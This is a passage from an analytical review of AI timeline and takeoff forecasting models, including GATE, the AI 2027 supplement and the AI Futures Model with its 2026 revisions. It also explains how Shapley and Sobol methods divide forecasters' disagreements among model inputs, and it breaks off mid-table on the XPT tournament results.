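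In the default results, the planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) call the growth forecast far too aggressive to be plausible, although both of them worked on the model. They can't fully explain why the investment figure is so much higher than what companies spend.

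Potlogea and Ho tried to moderate the results with three add-ons. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, another makes investors unsure how many tasks AI can automate, and the third prevents workers from moving out of automated tasks. The first two together reduce initial investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output. With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks. They take this as evidence that rapid growth is more robust than they had expected, but admit that adding bottlenecks until the numbers look reasonable risks forcing the model to give a desired answer.

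Epoch AI cautions against relying on GATE's exact figures. Its launch post, also titled *GATE* (2025), recommends treating the results as a qualitative description. The documentation warns that the model is likely to make poor predictions close to and after full automation. One reason is that training has value in GATE only because it lets AI do more human tasks. Once AI can do them all, the planner stops allocating compute to training, even though people might still want AI that can do things no human can. *Epoch impact report 2025* lists fitting the model to real data and refining its equations and parameters as remaining work.

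GATE also treats the loop differently from Davidson's model, in which AI systems carry out research themselves. In GATE, research depends on money, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer and raising the return on investment. Potlogea and Ho point out that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without a similar boom in the wider economy. For software to progress that fast in GATE, the entire economy would have to grow by something like 1,000% a year. Erdil, who initiated the project, later traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to the possibility of such an explosion, and GATE can't represent Kokotajlo's side of that disagreement.

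### Two reviews

Epoch AI published reviews of GATE by Ben Golub, an economist, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Golub thought GATE would become a benchmark for economic work on AI. His only real disagreement was with the idea that society accumulates AI workers. He thought it accumulates algorithms, software and specialised hardware instead. He also considered it a significant limitation that the model uses a single constant for how well human and AI work complement each other. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and he suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions would not hold after such a change.

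Golub still saw great value in writing the equations down, because they give people "a starting point to argue about". When he commented on complementarity, for example, he could point to the exact parameter he thought should vary. But he found the paper hard to condense, and wanted a simpler version that showed one main insight.

Greenblatt had more trouble pinpointing his disagreement. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he writes that the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He objected that its assumptions effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than any human. After experimenting with the website, he thought he disagreed with the equations and couldn't compensate by changing the parameters. He wasn't sure, partly because the site was slow and one of his simulations never finished.

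### What the sliders leave out

An interactive playground lets users see how much changing a parameter moves the forecast, and its permitted ranges show which values the builders took seriously. In GATE's playground, the compute requirement can't be set below 10³³ FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor. Users can also adjust how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the economy, but they can't remove the effect.

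Sliders are less useful for checking how the program uses those numbers or whether it has solved the equations correctly. GATE searches for the planner's best decisions by trial and improvement, and the search can fail. In older documentation, Epoch AI advised users who got a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persisted.

GATE replaces Davidson's gap with a "FLOP gap fraction", which its documentation defines in two ways. The written description starts the gap where automation begins to rise, but the formula starts it at 20% automation. Those points are about two-thirds of an order of magnitude apart on the paper's automation curve. The default fraction of 55% corresponds to about six orders of magnitude.

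A bigger problem is that the documentation and the paper give different returns to software research. Both set λ at 0.14, but the documentation gives λ/φ as 1.25, while the paper sets φ at 0.32, which makes the ratio 0.44. The figure of 1.25 describes returns to researchers' effort. The paper lowers λ to convert effort into dollars but leaves φ unchanged, so the ratio falls. If spending on software research grew by 20% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by 25% a year with the first ratio and by about 9% with the second, ignoring the ceiling on software gains. A user would have to read the playground's code to find out which ratio it uses.

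## The AI 2027 supplement and the AI Futures Model

Davidson's model and GATE both use a guess, based on comparisons with the human brain, about how much computation full automation needs. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 supplement to AI 2027 instead uses a trend in the tasks that AI systems can already complete. In December 2025, the group combined this trend with a feedback loop like Davidson's in the AI Futures Model, and it has revised its forecasts three times since.

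### A scenario and its supplement

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027. Its AI systems then take over research, and within about a year they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had made the scenario as concrete and quantitative as possible because claims about the future are often too vague. They encouraged readers to argue with it and planned to award prizes for the best alternatives.

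The timelines supplement and its code let doubtful readers find the assumption they dispute, which they couldn't do from the story alone. But the authors chose the scenario's date before they worked on the timelines forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and that developers had hardly begun to train it for those. By the time they worked on the forecast, moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the forecast mainly explained their reasoning. At publication, 2027 was still their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later.

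### Time horizons as an input

METR estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, usually by timing them, and records how often an AI completes tasks of each length. It fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates to find the task lengths at which the AI succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, called its 50% and 80% time horizons. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so forecasters have to specify which one they use. The AI Futures forecasters use the 80% horizon and count a task as completed only if the AI does it at least as quickly and cheaply as a human.

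The measurements supply two inputs, the current horizon and its doubling time. The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes. METR's first report gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but about three and a half months for the few models released from 2024 onward. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically.

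The current horizon has become harder to measure as AI has improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few hard enough tasks left. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

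Kokotajlo has also pointed out that METR tended to time more highly skilled people on the longer tasks, and that its curve-fitting can give an AI a shorter horizon after the AI improves at some tasks. He guessed that neither flaw makes much difference in practice. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* acknowledged the accusation that the group relies too heavily on extending straight lines, but defended a straight line as a good starting point.

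### From a time horizon to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The time-horizon-extension method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The forecaster chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and counts the doublings required to reach it. The median estimate for the first doubling is 4.5 months. The model then adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they release.

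Lifland's median for the required horizon was ten years of human work, at 2,000 hours per year, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work tasks timed with the best people, but required a longer horizon for METR's tasks and its way of timing them.

They were also unsure whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before), and 10% to doublings that get slower. The table shows how long after March 2025 the trend reaches different horizons, before any adjustment for AI speeding up research.

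| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

The difference between Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements changes the forecast date by 28 months if doublings take a constant time, but by only eight if each doubling is shorter than the last. With shortening doublings, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so even a requirement of a million years couldn't delay the date beyond that. Forecasters who disagree about the required horizon should therefore first check whether they agree about the shape of the trend.

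Lifland gives two arguments for superexponential growth. The first is that an AI that can do hundred-year tasks already has most of the skills for five-hundred-year tasks, whereas getting from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills. The second is that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. But neither argument establishes how quickly the doubling times shrink. Lifland considers this one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with strong disagreement about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

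The last step accounts for AI speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms contributed half of AI progress in 2024 and more computing power the other half. AI assistance multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that rises over time. Lifland's median estimate of that factor when the superhuman coder arrives was 8.5, and Jurkovic's was 5.5.

With Lifland's median inputs, the program predicted a superhuman coder in September 2028 if the doubling time was constant and in January 2027 if growth was superexponential. Without help from AI, the arithmetic in the table, plus the two small adjustments, gives July 2031 and July 2028. Most of the difference presumably comes from AI assistance, which the program overestimated. If the factor was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, for example, the formula should have given 1.87 at the halfway point, but a bug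 made it 3.06. The authors later estimated that the bug had moved their median by about nine months.

### The second method

The supplement also contained a method called benchmarks and gaps, which Lifland trusted more. The method first forecasts when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research problems, then adds time for everything the benchmark doesn't test. Lifland allowed 18 months at the 2024 pace for longer tasks, six months for working without ready-made feedback, and three months for larger codebases, among other gaps.

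Estimating each gap separately makes disagreements easier to locate. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18 months for AI to become able to work without feedback, three times as long as Lifland did, but only 13 months for it to handle longer tasks. They doubted that AI would soon be able to plan as well as people when feedback is scarce.

In April 2025, Lifland's medians were 2027 from the first method and 2028 from the second. FutureSearch's median from the second was 2032. After considering factors outside the models, Lifland settled on 2030, Jurkovic on 2028 and FutureSearch on 2033. A month later Lifland revised the equations, mainly to reflect diminishing returns to research, which moved his medians from the two methods to February 2029 and March 2030.

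### Automating coding

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, uses one set of equations to cover the period from current AI to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project divides the results into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which in the model may use up to 5% of a project's computing power. This milestone is less demanding than the superhuman coder, which must be far faster and more numerous than the people it replaces.

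METR plots time horizons against release dates, but the AI Futures Model plots them against effective compute. The user chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and the model extends the trend to estimate the effective compute at which AI reaches that horizon. It then forecasts when a company will have that much. The choice of axis matters because investment, chip production and research staff can't keep growing at their recent rates. That would slow the trend over time, while AI assistance could speed it up.

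In the model, software progress depends on coding labour, computing power for experiments, and skill at choosing and interpreting them. As effective compute increases, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which adds to coding labour. But in Kokotajlo's version, a hundredfold increase in coding labour is worth only about as much as making the coders ten times faster. Research also speeds up by less than coding does, because researchers still need computers to run the experiments.

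### Automating research taste

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also replace the project's human researchers. This requires research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher has as much research taste as the project's best human researcher.

The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the Automated Coder's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Better taste lets a company learn more from each experiment, which can help even when computing power is scarce.

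The model needs two numbers to represent this. One is how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute. The other is how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher does, for which Lifland used a factor of 3.7.

### What happens after full automation

In the third stage, AI does all the software research. As in Davidson's model, progress accelerates only if AI's improvements outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" if improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the one before. The project summarises the balance with a ratio, b, which is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one:

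b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r, the return to research, is above one, then b is below one and progress accelerates. The takeoff model for AI 2027 used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, so each doubling took 64% or 78% as long, respectively, as the one before. Lifland's median inputs in the new model imply an r of about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months, the first five doublings take 17 months in total when b is 0.7 and 45 months when b is 1.2. Lifland's inputs imply a 38% chance that b is below one and a 17% chance that it is below 0.7, so his uncertainty covers both outcomes.

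These figures leave out growth in computing power and further improvements in coding, which the full model includes. With Lifland's inputs, the full model gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60% in his own forecast because the model omits AI automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

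The model also links an earlier Automated Coder to a faster takeoff, because an AI that needs little effective compute to automate coding probably needs little additional compute to automate research. Kokotajlo was unsure about this and suggested that a late takeoff might instead be extremely fast, since companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then.

### Measured inputs, guesses and the website

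Users can change the inputs at aifuturesmodel.com. The table lists the main ones and the basis for the authors' values.

| Input | What it controls | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | How fast the current trend is | METR's measurements, with a judgement about which years to use |
| Change from one doubling to the next | Whether the trend is exponential, superexponential or slower | Mostly intuition |
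| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | How far the trend has to continue | Intuition |
| Current coding uplift | How much AI already speeds up software engineers | Surveys, an experiment and judgement |
| Improvement in research taste | How quickly AI becomes better at choosing experiments | AI's past progress through the human range on other measures |
| Top researchers compared with median ones | How much the best research taste is worth | Judgement |

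Lifland tried to choose the second input without being swayed by the resulting date. He wrote down how much harder he thought various jumps in task length would be, then looked for the value that best matched his answers. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data, although his main reason for expecting superexponential growth didn't depend on that data. He ended up with a 90% chance of superexponential growth, over a wide range of rates, including some so close to constant that the difference would hardly matter before the milestone arrived.

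Asking a simpler question avoids some of the dependence on uncertain inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) adapts the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The author suspects that current trends will produce extremely powerful AI even without the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that drive the original model.

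### The revisions of April and August 2026

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians after they had adjusted the models' output.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

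Although the new milestone was easier, the forecasts moved later in December 2025, mostly because the authors had changed their equations. The April 2026 shift came mainly from new data and inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a new version of METR's time horizon measurements and results from three recent models. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5.

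Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change shortens the forecast by about six months, or less if growth is superexponential. The faster doubling time has a larger effect if many doublings remain, and with ten left at a constant rate it shortens the forecast by 15 months.

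By August, the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, partly because it wasn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. The group added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, and users can switch between all three on the website.

The first alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The user enters the current uplift and how quickly it is growing. Those two numbers and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed determine when AI will be able to do all coding tasks.

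The second alternative uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The model assumes that revenue grows exponentially with AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, and the user guesses how much revenue the developer will have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was about a year's progress. The authors expected growth to slow and used median estimates of fivefold to sevenfold revenue growth a year.

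All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. But the same people made all the guesses, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

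Kokotajlo gave some weight to a fourth method, which doesn't use the model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to 75%. In the scenario, an Automated Coder arrives 1.75 years after the April 2025 start. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027.

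The August version also made takeoff somewhat slower, because a company in the model now has to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms. It clarified that the forecast assumes AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

### A model with three inputs

The August update included a much simpler model of coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. The time until the Automated Coder is

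months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Lifland and colleagues counted from August 2026 and got May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

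| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months to go | Extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | – |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | 12 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | 21 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | 4 |

The uplift needed at the milestone, which nobody can observe yet, matters least. Doubling it from 20 to 40 adds only five months. The current uplift matters a lot if it is close to 1, because the first small gains then take many doublings. At a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is about 44 months.

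The doubling time has the largest effect in the table because it multiplies the whole wait. Kokotajlo based his estimate partly on surveys of Anthropic employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. He chose a longer one because the second survey concerned an unusually capable model and colleagues he respected thought progress was slower.

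Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the true gain, the measured doubling time is still correct and the forecast date moves by only one doubling, or five months. If they exaggerate more with each new model, the doubling time is wrong and the forecast could be off by years. People who disagree about the surveys should therefore ask whether the exaggeration is growing, as well as how large it is.

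A reader's comment on the update pointed out a weakness in the simple model's last step. An AI can speed up coding enormously and still be unable to work without people. If it did 95% of the coding instantly and humans did the remaining 5%, coding would be 20 times as fast, but a company still couldn't finish the work without its engineers. The full model avoids this problem because the Automated Coder arrives only when AI can do every coding task.

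In the full model, the doubling time can also shorten as AI automates more tasks and speeds up research. This may partly explain why Kokotajlo's final median in August, which was November 2027, was six months earlier than the simple model's date.

### The November 2026 update

The latest revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

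They didn't have time to rebuild the model, so they filtered its simulations, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these runs was February 2027. Very few of the original simulations had reached that speed-up, so this date depends on the model being accurate in its most extreme cases. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the acceleration since then had been less steep than in most of the runs they had kept.

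Simpler extrapolations gave somewhat later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste pointed to July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI increased their productivity pointed to mid-2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR's estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to expert-level AI in every field as another research milestone, so evidence of faster research brings forward the dates of both. Many people with long timelines dispute that step because they expect AI to need slow-to-collect data from other fields. Tadepalli also thought that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration. If so, the speed-up from AI is smaller than 1.7, and the filter selected the wrong simulations.

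## Dividing a gap in dates among the inputs

When two forecasters disagree about several inputs to the same model, the number of years each input accounts for can depend on the order in which they compare the inputs.

Suppose Anna and Ben use the simplest compute equation, which divides the orders of magnitude of compute still needed by the number gained each year. Both put the largest training run today at 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Anna thinks transformative AI requires 10³⁵ and expects growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so her wait is 13.3 years. Ben thinks it requires 10³² and expects 1.0 a year, so his is 5 years. The table gives the wait in years for each combination of their inputs.

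| Requirement | Growth of 0.6 (Anna) | Growth of 1.0 (Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ (Anna) | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| 10³² (Ben) | 8.3 | 5.0 |

If Anna adopts Ben's growth rate first, her wait falls from 13.3 years to 8.0, so growth accounts for 5.3 years of the 8.3-year gap and the requirement for the other 3.0. If she adopts his requirement first, the requirement accounts for 5.0 years and growth for 3.3. Growth therefore looks like the better topic for them to discuss under the first order, and the requirement under the second.

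Both calculations are correct. They differ because the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. Anna and Ben are three orders of magnitude apart on the requirement, and each order takes 1.67 years at her growth rate but only one year at his. If Anna tried each of Ben's numbers separately, keeping her own value for the other input, she would get reductions of 5.3 and 5.0 years, which add up to two years more than the gap. If Ben did the same with her numbers, he would get increases of 3.3 and 3.0 years, which add up to two years less than the gap.

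### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages the results over every possible order:

an input's share = average, over all orders, of the change in the date when that input is switched

Growth's share of the gap is (5.3 + 3.3) ÷ 2 = 4.3 years, and the requirement's share is (3.0 + 5.0) ÷ 2 = 4.0 years. The shares always add up to the gap, and an input on which both parties agree has a share of zero.

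The number of model runs required doubles with each additional disputed input. Ten disputed inputs can be switched in 3.6 million orders, but covering them all takes only 1,024 runs, one for each combination of the two parties' values. The sixteen main inputs in the playground for Davidson's model would take 65,536 runs. A random sample of orders gives a good approximation with fewer runs.

The average is a convention, and it depends on what counts as one input. Suppose Anna and Ben split growth into two inputs, spending and algorithms, which each account for half of their disagreement about growth. The requirement's share then falls from 4.0 years to 3.9, although neither has changed their mind.

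Anna and Ben could avoid this dependence on order by comparing ratios. Anna's wait is 2.67 times as long as Ben's because she has 1.6 times as far to go and expects each order of magnitude of progress to take 1.67 times as long. Those factors are the same whichever input is changed first. This works only because the equation is a single division. In a model where AI speeds up its own development, the ratios also depend on the order.

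The shares also don't predict how far apart Anna and Ben would be if they resolved part of their dispute. They would still be 3 years apart if they agreed on Ben's growth rate, and 5 years apart if they agreed on Anna's. If new evidence convinced both that growth was only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, they would be 10 years apart, further than when they started.

### Why sensitivity doesn't measure disagreement

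How much an input contributes to a disagreement depends on how far apart the parties' values for it are, as well as on how strongly it affects the forecast. If today's largest run turned out to be 10²⁸ effective FLOP instead of 10²⁷, Anna's wait would fall by 1.7 years and Ben's by 1.0. But they both entered 10²⁷, so the current level accounts for none of the gap between their dates.

One input to the AI Futures Model is how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, which helps determine how fast progress accelerates once AI automates research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised his estimate from a factor of 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo already used 4, so this input no longer explains any of the difference between their median settings. They still disagreed about how quickly AI's research taste improves, which Lifland put at 2.3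 on the model's scale and Kokotajlo at 3.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a forecast moves when an input changes, but disputants want to know how much of the gap between their dates comes from each input. The simplest version changes one input at a time, from a low value to a high one, and keeps the others at their best guesses. It needs only two runs per input, but it misses interactions, such as the one in Cotra's spreadsheet between the speed of algorithmic progress and its limit.

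Variance-based analysis, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, lets all the inputs vary over their ranges at once. The basic Sobol index of an input is

S = variance of the average date given that input ÷ total variance of the date

An input's first-order sensitivity index is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. The index can therefore help researchers decide what to measure next, which *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists among the main purposes of such analysis.

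Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ and growth is between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, starting from 10²⁷. The requirement accounts for 51% of the variance in the date, growth for 44%, and their interaction for the remaining 5%. If the forecaster narrowed the range for growth to between 0.9 and 1.1, its share would drop to about 3%, even though the equation hadn't changed. With the original range, growth would account for 44% of this forecaster's variance even if an opponent used the same range for it.

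Modellers often also report a total Sobol index, which adds all of an input's interactions to its own effect. In this example the totals are 56% and 49%, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) describes this as redundant information. The Shapley method can divide variance as well as a gap in dates. It splits the interaction equally between the two inputs, giving 53% and 47%.

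Sobol indices also assume that the inputs are independent. If they aren't, the indices no longer separate individual effects from interactions, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. Shapley shares are still never negative and add up to 100%, but they can mislead because two inputs that always rise and fall together each get half of the variance they account for, even if one of them doesn't appear in the equations.

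### Which inputs dominate the published models

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, changed each input of the Full Takeoff Model from a "conservative" value to an "aggressive" one and left the rest fixed. He ranked the most important inputs as follows:

1. The computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel
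4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research
7. How far extra computation at run time can replace computation in training

This ranking applies to the length of takeoff, so people who disagree about dates can't simply adopt it. The labels can also mislead them, because a narrow FLOP gap is labeled "aggressive" even though it delays full automation.

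Davidson also chose the conservative and aggressive ends of each range to cover what he considered plausible, so they needn't match the positions of any two people who disagree. If two users had nearly the same training requirement but very different penalties for parallel work, the penalty (third on the list) would explain much more of their gap than the training requirement (first).

When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, his model's median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, or a little under two years per order of magnitude. In a separate comparison with Cotra's model, he raised the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP, which delayed the date by 19 years in her model but by only 12 in his, from 2038 to 2050. He had also widened the FLOP gap from three orders of magnitude to six, which brings full automation forward, so raising the requirement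 alone would have delayed it by more than 12 years. Still, the number of years two people assign to a disputed input depends on which model they have agreed to use.

In the AI Futures Model, a few inputs matter far more than the rest, and the website puts the five most influential on its main sliders. For forecasts based on time horizons, one of the most important inputs is how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. The AI Futures Project observed that people disagree strongly about this input and that it can lead to vastly different predictions.

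The effect of assuming superexponential growth depends on the doubling time. Switching to exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months instead of his usual 5.5, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2030 for the exponential trend. A reader who made growth exponential on the website got 2042. The five-year figure is therefore the effect of superexponential growth given Kokotajlo's other inputs.

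In its smaller model, METR varied each input while sampling the others from their ranges, so that the analysis relied less on any one person's best guesses. It found that two inputs affected the results much more than the others.

### Dividing a gap between two models

The December 2025 post also splits the gap between two models' forecasts into parts measured in years. With Lifland's median inputs, the time-horizon model behind AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model predicted one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains the five-year difference as follows.

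| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added to the equations | 1 year |

Roughly two of the five years come from changed numbers and three from changed equations, including the correction of a bug. This division shows that new data played a fairly small part. But the changes probably interact, so calculating their effects in a different order could give different shares. For example, slower growth in computing power matters more in a model where experiments need computing power.

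The five-year gap also depends on the starting point. The gap is only 3.25 years when measured from September 2028, the older model's date with exponential growth. The comparison uses the older model's superexponential version because the new median inputs are superexponential too.

### Disagreements that medians hide

Two people can have the same median date and still disagree a great deal. Suppose both expect growth of exactly one order of magnitude a year from 10²⁷, but one thinks the requirement is between 10³¹ and 10³³ and the other thinks it is between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵. If every exponent in those ranges is equally likely, both medians are five years, but the first person gives no chance of arrival within three years and the second gives one in six. Because their medians have no gap to divide, they would have to divide the gap in that probability, or in their 90th percentiles, to find this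 disagreement.

Two people can agree on how likely each value of every input is and still disagree about which values occur together. Suppose Carla and Dev both think that requirements of 10³⁰, 10³² and 10³⁴ are equally likely, and so are growth rates of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Carla expects fast growth if the requirement is low, because a cheaper project is easier to fund. Dev expects fast growth if the requirement is high, because developers would have to invest more to meet it.

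| Requirement | Carla's growth rate | Carla's wait | Dev's growth rate | Dev's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 1.5 | 2 years | 0.5 | 6 years |
| 10³² | 1.0 | 5 years | 1.0 | 5 years |
| 10³⁴ | 0.5 | 14 years | 1.5 | 4.7 years |

Carla and Dev both have a median of five years, but Carla gives a one-in-three chance of a 14-year wait, while Dev expects to wait no more than six years. Copying one input's range from Carla's version of the model to Dev's would change nothing, because the ranges are already identical.

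Davidson built correlations like Carla's into his simulations. He assumed investment could grow faster if the training requirement was low, and that a high requirement tended to go with a wide FLOP gap. He later thought he had made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes. He also discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This lowered the median FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened the median takeoff by about a year, although his best guess for the gap did not change.

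The AI Futures Project similarly assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly in research taste. In Lifland's simulations, the chance of a taste-only feedback loop at least as aggressive as AI 2027's was 17% overall and 35% among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Someone who accepted all of his ranges but treated the two abilities as unrelated would expect a weaker connection between early automation and a fast takeoff.

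Some differences in the tails come from adjustments forecasters make outside the model rather than from its inputs. In December 2025, Lifland's adjustments for factors outside the model moved his median for the Automated Coder by less than two years but his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026, Halstead thought the model was too confident when run with his inputs, so he cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Dividing a gap among the model's inputs can't account for these changes, so forecasters who want to explain a gap in their published dates have to compare their adjustments as well.

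## What happened when disputants entered their own inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) forecast a wide range of catastrophic risks. They discussed the questions in teams, wrote down their reasoning and could win prizes for the best explanations. A few questions were about the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. In 2023, the institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar used the answers to these questions as inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet.

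The tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI needs, so the exercise kept Cotra's distribution for that. It therefore tests only the part of her model that estimates how soon a developer could afford a given training run.

### The superforecasters' inputs

Thirty-one or thirty-two superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their medians with Cotra's numbers.

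| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
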